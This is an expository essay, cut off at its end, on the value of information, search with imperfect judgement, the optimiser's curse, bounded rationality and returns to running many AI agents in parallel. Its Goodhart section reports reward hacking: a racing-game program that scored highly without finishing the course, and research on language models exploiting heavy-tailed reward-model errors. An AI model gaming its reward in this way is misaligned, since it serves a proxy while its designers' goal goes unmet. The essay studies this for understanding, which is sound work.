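The same thing can happen when the agent can adjust its action by tiny amounts. Suppose a farmer expects either 0 or 20 millimetres of rain, with equal probability, and plans her irrigation around a single estimate, with a loss equal to the square of her error. With no forecast, she plans for 10 millimetres and loses 100. A forecast with 51% accuracy moves her estimate to 10.2 or 9.8 and reduces her expected loss by only 0.04. Raising the accuracy from 60% to 61% reduces it by 0.84, and raising it from 99% to 100% reduces it by almost 4. Even the weakest forecast changes her plan, but a small change from her original estimate barely reduces her expected loss.

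Radner and Stiglitz's result assumes a finite number of possible states and signals. *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* points out that this assumption excludes most models of how agents decide what information to acquire, and finds conditions that produce the same effect in a more general setting. The result also depends on how we measure the amount of information. Whitmeyer finds that under one natural measure, returns diminish or stay constant throughout. For example, suppose a laboratory has some chance of running the perfect test and otherwise reports nothing. Each percentage point of that chance is worth the same 0.3 to the company.

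Small improvements matter most to an agent that is nearly undecided. If success paid 75 instead of 100, the project would be worth 0 without a test, and the 55% test would add 3. An agent that faces many decisions will be nearly undecided in some of them, so a slight improvement in its general ability to predict is likely to be worth something overall, even if it is worthless for most individual choices.

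### Ranking sources of information

The 80% test is better than the 60% test for any project and any agent. Someone with the 80% test can imitate the 60% test by reversing each result with probability 1/3, since 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6, and adding this noise can't help them.

In 1951, the statistician David Blackwell turned this idea into a general ordering of information sources. One source ranks at least as high as another if we could produce the second from the first by adding noise. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when every expected-utility maximiser would do at least as well with the first source in every decision problem. Good's theorem is a special case, because we can always imitate having no evidence by ignoring the evidence we have.

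Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, describes this equivalently in terms of plans. With a perfect weather forecast, you can follow the plan of carrying an umbrella exactly when it rains. With a forecast that is right 70% of the time, no rule for responding to it lets you follow that plan. One source is more informative than another if and only if it makes more plans available in every decision problem.

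For many pairs of information sources, neither is better for every decision. Suppose test A approves every good project but also half of the bad ones, while test B rejects every bad project but also half of the good ones. For the original project, A adds 15 to the expected payoff and B adds 10. If failure cost 200 instead of 50, B would add 20 and A would add nothing, because the project would be too risky even after A approved it. Neither test is a noisy version of the other, so which is better depends on what mistakes cost. Likewise, a forecaster whose predictions suit one set of decisions may be a poor adviser for another, even if their overall accuracy is high.

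### Bits, wealth and control

Information theory measures information in bits, without reference to any decision, so bits do not in general measure usefulness. The mutual information between a signal and an outcome is the average amount by which the signal reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The 55% test has about 0.007 bits of mutual information with the project's success, but it is worth nothing to the company.

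In 1956 John Kelly, a scientist at Bell Labs, found a case in which they do. His gambler bets repeatedly, reinvests his winnings and receives tips about the outcomes. Kelly showed that the tips raise the highest growth rate the gambler can achieve by exactly their mutual information with the outcomes. If he stakes a fraction *f* of his wealth on each even-money bet and wins with probability *p*, his growth rate in doublings per bet is

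G = *p* log₂(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *f*)

The growth rate is highest when *f* = 2*p* − 1. With fair coins and no tips, *p* is 0.5, so he should stake nothing and his wealth doesn't grow. If his tips are right 60% of the time, he should stake 20% of his wealth on each bet, and the growth rate is 0.029 bits per bet, which doubles his money about every 34 bets. If they are right 90% of the time, he should stake 80%, and the rate is 0.531 bits, which doubles his money about every two bets. Tips that are right 51% of the time give only about 0.0003 bits, so here too the first small improvement over chance adds very little.

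The result depends on the gambler caring about long-run growth, which amounts to valuing wealth by its logarithm. A gambler who wanted to maximise his average wealth would stake everything each time, and with tips that are right 60% of the time, he would have about a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten bets. The result also depends on someone continuing to accept larger bets at the same odds.

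The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd found a similar limit on control in 2000. They considered a controller that tries to make the state of a system less uncertain, such as a thermostat that keeps a room close to one temperature. Observing the system can reduce its uncertainty, beyond the best the controller could achieve without observing, by at most the mutual information between the controller and the system:

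reduction with observation ≤ best reduction without observation + mutual information

A valve is equally likely to be open or closed, and a controller can either leave it alone or switch it. If the controller acts without knowing the valve's position, the valve stays equally likely to be open or closed. With a sensor that is right 80% of the time, the controller can get the valve closed 80% of the time. This removes about 0.28 bits of uncertainty, equal to the information the sensor provides. If the controller could instead release a spring that closes the valve from either position, it would remove the full one bit of uncertainty without a sensor.

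This bound covers one step of control and only one kind of goal. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) examines how much we could learn about an environment from the actions of an agent that collects rewards over many steps. The environment has *n* states, and the agent can take any of *m* actions in each. A policy assigns one action to each state. The current state and the action together determine the probabilities of the next state. Someone who starts with no idea of these probabilities and learns which policy is optimal gains exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits about the environment, as long as some states bring more reward than others.

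The proof works by counting policies, of which there are *m*ⁿ for *m* actions and *n* states. Swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is best into an equally likely environment where another is best. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of environments, and learning which one is optimal rules out the environments where another policy is best. With three states and two actions there are eight policies, so learning the optimal one provides three bits of information. A complete description of the same environment would need twelve probabilities, each with unlimited precision. The agent needs far less information because most details of the environment would never change what it does.

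The result describes the policy and doesn't cover how the agent stores the information. An agent might have reached the optimal policy by luck. The figure depends on every action being equally promising at the start. If some actions are usually safe and others usually harmful, learning the optimal policy gives us less information, because we could have guessed part of it.

### Agents that refuse free evidence

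Good's theorem can fail under some theories of rational choice that don't require agents to maximise expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak, for example, allows a rational agent to give extra weight to bad outcomes. Her formula starts with the utility of the worst outcome, then adds the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. For a cautious agent, this function might be the square of the probability.

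Ye works through an example with three possible states:

| | State 1 (probability 1/6) | State 2 (probability 1/3) | State 3 (probability 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second lottery | −1 | 4 | 0 |

The cautious agent values the first lottery at 0.28 and the second at 0.14, so it prefers the first. Suppose it could find out for free whether state 3 is the true one. If it is, both lotteries pay 0. If it isn't, the agent values them at 1.11 and 1.22 and switches to the second. Finding out therefore leads to the same payoffs as choosing the second lottery now, which the agent considers worse than choosing the first, so it refuses the information.

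By the standard of expected utility, the agent is wrong to refuse the evidence. The second lottery has an expected utility of 1.17 and the first only 0.67, so the evidence would have led it to the better option. Buchak's defenders reply that expected utility is the wrong standard for someone who reasonably cares about risk. Buchak's *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) argues that avoiding evidence is rational when the possible gains don't make up for the risk of being misled.

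Many people's preferences seem to have this structure. Pettigrew discusses a pair of choices from the economist Maurice Allais, based on a lottery with 100 tickets. In the first, you can have £1 million for certain, or a gamble in which tickets 1 to 89 pay £1 million, ticket 90 pays nothing and the last ten pay £5 million. In the second, you can have £1 million if your ticket is one of the last eleven, or £5 million if it is one of the last ten. Allais claimed that many people take the certain million in the first choice and the £5 million gamble in the second. If they learned that their ticket was one of the last eleven, the two choices would become identical. They would then have to abandon their preference in one of them, so in that choice they would rather not find out.

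Similar trouble arises when an agent has imprecise probabilities, meaning a range of probabilities for an event instead of a single number. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, describe two urns of ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent doesn't know how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The agent can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

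Before the agent learns which urn the coin selected, the probability of black is exactly one half, and the bet's expected value is 1. Once it knows the urn, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, and the expected value anything from −1 to 3. An agent that judges each option by its worst possible expected value will then decline the bet and get 0. It can foresee this, so it would pay any amount less than 1 to avoid learning which urn was selected. Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if some alternative is better according to every probability in the range. That rule sometimes allows the agent to pay to stay ignorant but never requires it.

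Ahmed and Salow's counterexample concerns an agent that does maximise expected utility. The agent looks briefly at an unmarked clock whose hand points to one of 60 positions, and it can judge the position only to within one. If the hand is at 53, the agent learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the agent becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even when it is odd. Whenever the number is even, the agent becomes two-thirds confident that it is odd. If a ticket on odd and a ticket on even each cost 60 cents and pay $1 when correct, an agent that looks always buys the losing ticket, while an agent that doesn't look buys neither.

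One objection is that someone who knew they had learned "52, 53 or 54" could work out that the hand must be at 53. Ahmed and Salow reply that people can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is. They claim only to have shown that Good's theorem depends on a disputed view of perception.

In all three cases the agent could avoid the harm by looking and then acting as if it hadn't. It could keep the first lottery, take the bet on the marble, or buy neither ticket. Ye builds on this idea to propose a replacement principle, that more evidence is never worse for an agent that is certain to follow whichever available plan looked best beforehand. Keeping to the plan is difficult because the agent will prefer something else once it has the evidence. Bradley and Steele compare the problem to that of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would otherwise jump overboard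 when he heard the sirens.

### Badly wrong beliefs

An agent can satisfy every assumption of Good's theorem and still lose by gathering evidence, because the theorem is about the gain the agent should expect given its own probabilities. As Torsell explains, Hosiasson separately showed that a bettor facing a series of similar bets would actually gain at least as much with more evidence, assuming the bettor's probabilities match how often the events occur.

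Suppose the company pays a consultant it believes is right 80% of the time, but his reports are no more accurate than coin tosses. The company expects to earn an average of 26 per project by following his advice, compared with 10 if it invested in every project, so it should be willing to pay him up to 16 per project. In fact, following his advice leads it to invest in a random half of the projects, and it earns an average of only 5 across all the projects.

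A mistake about the project itself can also make good evidence useless. If the company thinks the chance of success is 5% when it is really 40%, even a positive result from a test that really is 80% accurate raises its estimate to only 17%, and it never invests. A perfect test would correct the mistake unless the company had ruled out success altogether, because updating on evidence can't raise a probability of zero.

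Kelly's gambler can make this kind of mistake. If he thinks his tips are right 60% of the time but they are right only half the time, he will stake 20% of his wealth on each bet and typically lose half of it every 34 bets. If the tips really were right 60% of the time, his wealth would typically double about as fast.

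## How searching more options helps, and how errors of judgement undo it

An agent can do better by considering more options, as well as by getting better information about the ones it already has. Someone who views ten flats will usually end up in a better one than someone who takes the first flat on the list, even if both judge flats equally well.

The simplest model of search is to draw options at random and keep the best. Suppose the options' values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The expected value of the best of *N* independent options is then

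E(best of *N*) = *μ* + *σ* × *a*(*N*)

where *a*(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

Suppose flats at the same rent differ in what they are worth to a tenant, with a standard deviation of £100 a month. On average, the best of ten is worth £154 a month more than a typical flat. Another 90 viewings add £97, and 900 more add only £73, or about 8p per viewing.

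Returns fall this quickly because very good options are rare. About one option in 44 lies at least two standard deviations above the mean, one in 741 at least three, and one in 32,000 at least four. For large *N*, *a*(*N*) is close to √(2 ln *N*), which grows more slowly than a logarithm. Each doubling of *N* still adds about one bit of optimisation power, but a smaller gain in value each time. Going from 10 draws to 20 adds 0.33 standard deviations, and going from 500 to 1,000 adds 0.20.

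The benefit of searching more options depends heavily on how their values are distributed. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of ten averages 0.91 and the best of 100 averages 0.99, so searching further adds almost nothing. Suppose instead that the chance that an option is worth more than *x* is 1/*x*², for any *x* above 1. The best of ten is then worth about 5.7 on average and the best of 1,000 about 56, so an agent facing options like these should search much longer.

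### Searching with structure

Most real searches avoid the slow growth of random drawing by using what the searcher learns along the way, which random drawing ignores.

One method is to divide the problem into subgoals. If each dial on the four-digit lock clicked at the right digit, the blind searcher could set the dials one at a time and would need at most 40 attempts instead of 10,000. An eight-digit code would take at most 80 attempts instead of 100 million.

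Another is pruning, which means discarding a group of options without examining each one. A chess player who sees that a move would let the opponent take their queen doesn't need to work out how bad the opponent's other replies are. Chess programs apply this rule throughout the tree of possible moves. If each position has 35 legal moves, looking three moves ahead for each side leads to about 1.8 billion final positions. A program that tries the most promising moves first can reach the same decision as a full search after examining about 86,000 of them.

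A third uses the gradient, which gives the direction in which small changes improve the result fastest. Suppose a design has 1,000 adjustable numbers. A small random change to all of them makes the design worse about half the time. When it helps, it typically achieves only about 2.5% of the improvement from a step of the same size along the gradient.

All these methods rely on the problem having a structure the agent can recognise. If a lock clicks only when all four digits are right, the agent can't use the clicks to find the digits one at a time. Following the gradient leads to the top of the nearest hill, which may not be the highest one. If the parts of a plan interact, improving each part separately can leave the agent with a plan that no single change improves, even though a better plan exists.

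The disagreement over how much search can achieve is partly about whether to expect such structure. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) gives the pessimistic argument that most interesting tasks in computer science need exponentially more computing power for a linear gain in performance. If so, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would do only logarithmically more work than one. He also gives the counterargument that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", but it points to a real limit of the pessimistic argument, which is strongest when an agent applies more computation to the same method, whereas evolution was changing the brain that did the searching.

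### Judging options imperfectly

So far the searcher has known exactly what each option is worth. In practice it has only an estimate. Let *r* be the correlation between the estimates and the true values, so that *r* = 1 means perfect judgement and *r* = 0 means the estimates are useless. If both follow normal distributions, an option whose estimate is *z* standard deviations above average has a true value that is only *r* × *z* standard deviations above average, on average. The expected gain from picking the highest estimate is therefore

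gain = *r* × *σ* × *a*(*N*)

With ten options and *r* = 0.5, the gain is 0.77 standard deviations. Raising *r* to 0.9 increases the gain to 1.39. To get the same gain with *r* at 0.5, the agent would need about 215 options.

Suppose *r* is 0.5 for a tenant who judges flats by their photographs and 0.9 for one who visits them. By visiting ten flats, a tenant can expect to find one as good as by looking at photographs of 215. If a visit takes an hour and a set of photographs takes a minute, looking at the photographs still takes about six hours less. Better judgement helps more per option, but an agent may save time by looking at more options instead.

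Searching many options can't make up for very poor judgement, however. With *r* = 0.1, picking from 10,000 options gains 0.39 standard deviations, less than the 0.56 that an agent with perfect judgement gains by picking the better of two.

### The optimiser's curse

An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if its estimates are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In its simplest example, three options are all worth 0, and the agent's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the agent gets 0.85 less than it expected, on average.

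The general argument needs only unbiased estimates, meaning that each option's estimate is right on average:

1. Call the option with the highest estimate C, and the option that is really best B.
2. C's estimate is at least as high as B's, because the agent picked C.
3. B's estimate is right on average, so C's estimate averages at least B's true value.
4. B's true value is at least as high as C's. On average, then, C's estimate is at least as high as C's true value, and it is higher whenever errors sometimes affect the choice.

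The effect is smaller when one option is clearly better than the others. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their original simulation gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values and errors that still have a standard deviation of 1.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of picking the best | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
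| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The original paper's figure of 0.22 for the disappointment at a gap of 1 was too low, so the curse is more persistent than it first appeared. An agent that picks the best option nearly three quarters of the time still expects far too much from its choices.

Searching more options makes the disappointment worse. If estimates are unbiased, an agent with *r* = 0.9 and ten options expects its choice to be 1.7 standard deviations above average, and gets 1.4. An agent with *r* = 0.5 and 215 options also gets 1.4, but it expects 5.5. The two agents choose equally well, but the second might pay 3 for an option worth 1.4.

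The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average for options of that kind:

adjusted estimate = average + *k* × (estimate − average)

where *k* = *σ*² / (*σ*² + *τ*²), *σ* is the standard deviation of the options' true values and *τ* is the standard deviation of the errors. This is Bayes' theorem for normal distributions. An agent that applies it with the right figures is not disappointed on average, and Smith and Winkler describe the practice as "disciplined skepticism".

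If all the estimates are equally reliable, shrinking them toward the average changes what the agent expects but not which option it picks. If some are less reliable, shrinking can change the choice. Suppose projects of a certain kind are worth 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. The agent estimates project A at 150 from a quick study with a typical error of 30, and project B at 135 from a careful study with a typical error of 10. After shrinking, the estimates are about 115 for A and 128 for B, so the agent should pick B.

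An agent rarely knows the average and spread of its options in advance. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which Smith and Winkler use, estimates them from the whole set of options. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician, describes their paper and a similar one the statistician published a year later. The agent also needs to know how large its errors are. If it thinks its estimates are more accurate than they are, it will shrink them too little and still be disappointed.

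### When the measure differs from the goal

The errors in the last two examples were random, so they did not depend on an option's true value or on how the agent searched. An agent that optimises a proxy, a measurable stand-in for its goal, can face a different kind of error. Some options raise the proxy but do not help the goal, or harm it, and a better searcher is more likely to find them.

A student has ten hours to prepare for an exam. Each hour of study adds 5 marks, and each hour spent on exam tricks adds 8 marks but teaches him nothing. A student who doesn't know the tricks studies for ten hours and gets 50 marks. A more ingenious one finds them, gets 80 marks and learns nothing. More search makes the result worse here, whereas with ordinary random errors it still brings some gain. Economists and AI researchers know this as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a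 good one when people make it their target.

Whether the ingenious student failed depends on whose goal we mean. If he only wanted marks, he succeeded, and the school failed because it used marks to measure learning. If he wanted to learn and used practice marks to track his progress, he did not reach his own goal.

The same distinction applies to AI systems. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) mentions a program that researchers trained to play a racing video game using the wrong reward. The program scored highly without finishing the course, so it did what its training had rewarded but missed its designers' goal. Cases like this don't count against Bostrom's claim, which is about an agent's own final goals, but they do show that a more capable agent may serve someone else's purposes less well.

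Even random error can make search worthless if a few of the errors are enormous. Suppose the agent estimates the value of most options exactly, but for one option in 1,000, chosen by chance, its estimate is hundreds or thousands of standard deviations too high. If it searches ten options, it will probably not find one of these. If it searches 10,000, it almost certainly will, and it will then choose the option with the largest error, which is no better on average than one picked at random. The table compares this agent's results with those of two others, in standard deviations above the mean.

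| Options searched | Perfect judgement | Ordinary error (*r* = 0.5) | Rare, enormous errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 0.00 |

The agent with rare errors does much better than the one with ordinary errors until it searches too widely. It would do best to stop somewhere above 100 options.

Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider an agent that accepts any option whose proxy score, the true value plus an independent error, exceeds a threshold. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. If the error is heavy-tailed enough, and much more so than the true value, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted options falls back to the average for all options.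 If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options grows without limit.

This is because an extremely high score requires a huge true value or a huge error, both of which are very unlikely. If huge errors are much more common than huge true values, they account for nearly all of the highest scores.

Kwa and colleagues are mainly interested in how developers train language models. Developers often build a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate an answer, and train the language model to get high predicted ratings. To limit the effect of errors in the reward model, they add a penalty for moving far from the original language model's behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty may not help if the errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a language model behaves exactly as before, except that one time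 in 100,000 it gives an answer that the reward model mistakenly scores at a million. Its average score rises by 10, but its behaviour has hardly changed and its answers are no better.

To see whether this happens in practice, they used two reward models, the larger with seven billion parameters, to score tens of thousands of text sequences. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, and the sequences found by searching would have given a model very little extra reward for a very large penalty. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed, at least in these two models, which are small by today's standards.

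Light tails guarantee good results only if the errors are also independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues think they probably aren't in practice. They cite 2023 experiments by Gao and others in which training too far against an imperfect reward model reduced performance on the true objective. Independent, light-tailed errors shouldn't cause such a decline, so the reward models' errors were probably systematic, like the exam's.

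### Computation and strength in games

The benefit of searching more options is easy to measure in games because the winner is clear. Players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A common rule of thumb among chess programmers is that doubling a program's thinking time adds roughly 50 to 70 points, though the gain shrinks as thinking times get longer.

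At 60 Elo points per doubling, a program needs about a thousand times as much computation to gain 600 points. This looks like the exponential growth in computation in the pessimistic argument because Elo is a logarithmic scale. Each 60-point gain multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.41, so quadrupling the computation doubles the odds.

A small advantage can also matter more when it is repeated. If games can't end in a draw, a player with a 60-point Elo lead wins about 59% of single games but about 96% of 101-game matches. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on gwern.net, objects to the pessimistic argument partly because that argument leaves out such nonlinear returns.

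Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied Hex, a board game whose difficulty is easy to adjust by changing the board size. He trained many programs using AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself and then searches through possible moves during a game. The computation required grew exponentially with both the desired level of play and the size of the board. A program given ten times as much training could play equally well with roughly a tenth as much search.

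This trade-off fits the simple model. Training improves the program's judgement of each position, which raises *r*, and more search lets it examine more positions. Training uses compute once, whereas search uses it at every move.

Later work partly supports Jones's measurements. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports that playing strength also grows as a power of training computation in Connect Four and Pentago. Applied to Jones's results for small Hex boards, the same formula gives an exponent of about 1.3, which means that doubling the computation multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.5. The exponents for Connect Four and Pentago were close to each other but different from the one for Hex, perhaps because the games or the designs of the programs differ. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) uses Jones's data to study the effect of search with training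 held fixed, and finds that a smooth curve fitted to smaller searches accurately predicts the results of larger ones.

In 2024 OpenAI applied a similar idea to language models with o1, which it trained to reason at length before answering.

### Many agents working at once

Developers can now run thousands of AI agents in parallel. Each agent is a program built on a language model and can work on a task for hours. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in an 88-hour run. In a 2026 review on the blog Noahpinion, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that running more agents mainly gets results faster and does much less to solve harder problems.

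Naam ranks the possible returns to adding agents from best to worst. If output grows as the square root of the number of agents, doubling output takes four times as many agents. If the exponent is 0.1, it takes 1,024 times as many. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount of output, and with returns worse than logarithmic, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. He concludes from the clearest evidence on large teams that their returns are logarithmic or worse. Searching more options also has worse than logarithmic returns when the options are drawn at random from a normal distribution.

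Naam mainly criticizes models of how AI could speed up its own development. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software is probably improving faster than the required research effort is growing, so progress could accelerate. Naam points out that the paper's illustrative model assumes twice as many researchers will produce twice as many papers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* still expects automated research to produce explosive progress, but says that predicting when also requires considering how quickly technology improves our ability to use more research effort at once.

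Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* (2026) reports findings that support Naam. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, most of the improvement came from going from one agent to 10. A group of 100 was far ahead after two hours, but groups of 10 and 30 caught up when they had more time. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said he had no evidence that the Navier–Stokes problem needed 10,000 agents, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. He gave less than 10% of the credit to the use of many agents and most of the rest to the underlying model.

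Speed is valuable too, but adding agents to increase it also has diminishing returns. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the speed of a group of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agents grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At that rate, 100 agents would work about 10 to 25 times as fast as one. Ord notes that economists' estimates for human teams are similar.

The best reply to Naam is an experiment that changed how agents were organised. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 12 long tasks that could be scored automatically, including writing fast code for graphics processors and formalising a mathematical proof. Agents working alone soon reached the limit that Naam describes, and 50 of them achieved at least 81% of the gain from 100. The researchers then divided 100 agents into ten teams of ten, let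 the members of each team share notes on a forum, and kept the best team's result. On average, this result scored 27% higher than the best of 100 separate agents, and it was higher on 10 of the 12 tasks.

The formula for the best of *N* explains much of this. On one task, classifying the nodes of a network, single agents scored 52.1 on average with a standard deviation of 11.8. The formula predicts that the best of 100 will score 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1, which is 13% higher. The measured difference was 17%. Working together raised the average score by far more than having fewer attempts to choose from reduced the best score. Across all 12 tasks, the formula correctly predicted which method would win in nine. It was inaccurate where many attempts failed completely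 or scores reached a ceiling.

Performance did not keep improving as teams grew. On all four tasks tested with a single team of 100 agents, that team scored lower than both a team of 64 and the best of ten small teams. Agents copied one another's solutions, which helped small teams but probably made large ones settle too early on a single approach. Putting one agent in charge of assigning the work also made teams worse, because the others had to wait for it.

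This weakens Naam's claim that many agents add little on hard problems. The largest improvement was on the proof, where the best of 100 separate agents scored 19 out of 100 and the best team scored 55. But the experiment stopped at 100 agents, and choosing among more teams still brings the same diminishing returns. Each task also had only 10 or 11 teams, so each best-of-ten result depends heavily on one or two lucky runs.

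Other experiments give mixed results:

- In *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026), a team that used two to three times as much computation as a single agent only matched it on simulated household tasks, with both succeeding 73.9% of the time.
- *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that small teams outperformed single agents at programming, but at a higher cost and with the largest gains on easy tasks, the opposite of the pattern in the proof.
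- *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* covers 180 combinations of models, tasks and team designs. Once a single agent scored above about 45%, adding others brought little or even made the results worse. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* adds that teams did best on work that agents could divide up, and often did worse than a single agent when each step depended on the last.

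Understanding AI also describes a study from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley in which teams of agents beat single agents that had plenty of time. The teams also completed one task that a single agent never finished. They helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress.

Much research lacks such checks, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best team without a scorer would be a problem in itself. If a judge's estimates correlated at only 0.5 with the true scores, choosing among ten teams on the network task would add about 6.5 points instead of 13. The teams' average score would probably fall too, because their members also use the scorer to decide which ideas to keep.

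## What limited capacity does to a decision

Working out which option is best takes time and computing power, and every real agent has limited amounts of both. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon objected that standard theory required people to rank every possible outcome consistently by value and to know what each option would lead to, or at least the probabilities. He saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people do this when a choice is at all complex.

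In Simon's model, the agent has an aspiration level that separates satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones. The agent examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets this level, a strategy Simon named satisficing. One of his examples is a home seller who considers $15,000 an acceptable price and has to answer each offer before seeing the next.

Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000, and the owner has to sell by the third day. If she takes the first offer above $15,000, or whatever comes on the last day, she gets $16,875 on average. Simon showed that the best minimum price on any day equals what the seller can expect to get if she refuses that day's offer and sets the best minimums afterwards. Here the best minimums are $16,250 on the first day and $15,000 on the second, which raise her average to $16,953, only $78 more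 than the simple rule. Choosing the minimum badly costs her much more. If she holds out for $19,000 on the first two days, she averages $15,855.

To calculate the best prices, the seller needs almost complete information about the probabilities of future offers. Simon argued that people generally lack this information and don't know what more searching would cost them. His seller starts with a high price and adjusts it in response to the offers that come in. An agent's aspirations rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. A persistent agent looks for new options before it lowers its aspirations.

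Satisficing can save an enormous amount of work. Simon estimated that 16 moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, can be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways. By looking for a good move instead of the best one, he examined fewer than 100 lines of play in each of the two positions he tried. This works only if the player can recognise enough of the winning positions as clearly won. In a companion paper of 1956, Simon argued that simple rules can be enough for an animal with few needs in suitable surroundings. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's theory.

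### The best program for a given machine

Satisficing describes how limited agents behave, but it doesn't settle how an agent with a particular capacity ought to decide. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed to judge the agent's program instead of its individual actions. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well as any other program that its machine could run:

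*l*\* = the program *l* that maximises V(*l*, *M*, *E*)

Here *M* is the machine, *E* is the set of environments the agent may face, and V is the expected utility of running *l* on *M* in *E*. A chess program that searched to the end of the game would find a perfect move, but it would run out of time first. A program is bounded-optimal if it has the best expected score under tournament rules of all the programs that fit on the same computer, even if it often misses the best move.

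Russell and Subramanian give an example with three decision rules. The quick rule takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2, the middle rule takes 5 seconds and gives one worth 0.5, and the slow rule takes 7 seconds and gives one worth 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random moment in the next 10 seconds, and the agent then acts on the best answer it has. They calculate that running all three from quickest to slowest is worth 0.25 on average. The table extends the calculation to other programs and to a machine twice as fast.

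| Program | Original machine | Machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Quick rule alone | 0.160 | 0.180 |
| Middle rule alone | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| Slow rule alone | 0.210 | 0.455 |
| All three in order | 0.250 | 0.435 |

No program beats the middle rule on the original machine or the slow rule on the faster one. On the original machine, an agent that always tried to find the highest-quality answer would do worse than it could, because the deadline would usually pass before it finished.

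A better program can also improve decisions on the same machine. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter that has to read each address before the next letter arrives, using neural networks of which the slower ones are more accurate. Running a well-chosen sequence of networks, with faster ones first, scored about 7% higher than the best single network when letters came every ten seconds on average. The advantage grew as arrival times became more irregular, because the sequence nearly always had some answer ready.

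Finding the best program may take far more computation than running it. A designer can do this search once for a machine that will sort millions of letters, and an agent can do some of the work by learning. Russell and Subramanian prove that if such a sorter learns its rules from experience, it will, with high probability, fall short of the best program by at most the error in the rules plus twice the error in its estimates of their quality.

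Faster machines will not remove the need for such compromises. In *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, Liu (2026) considers an agent that knows how a signal arises but must work out what it implies. For example, an investor may understand how a company prepares its accounts but struggle to calculate how likely these accounts would be if the company were failing. Liu proves that unless one action is best in every state of the world, no algorithm can always find the best choice in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof relies on a standard but unproven assumption in complexity theory.

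Settling for an approximate answer doesn't necessarily help. Suppose carrying an umbrella guarantees at least 60% of the best possible payoff in any weather, and no other single action guarantees as much. Under a similar assumption, no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee even 61% after every possible signal. These worst-case results apply to algorithms that must work for any signal-generating process, so they don't show that ordinary decisions are this hard. Liu also finds that when the number of possible signals is limited, an agent can usually get close to the best average result by simulating the process many times.

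### Putting a price on information

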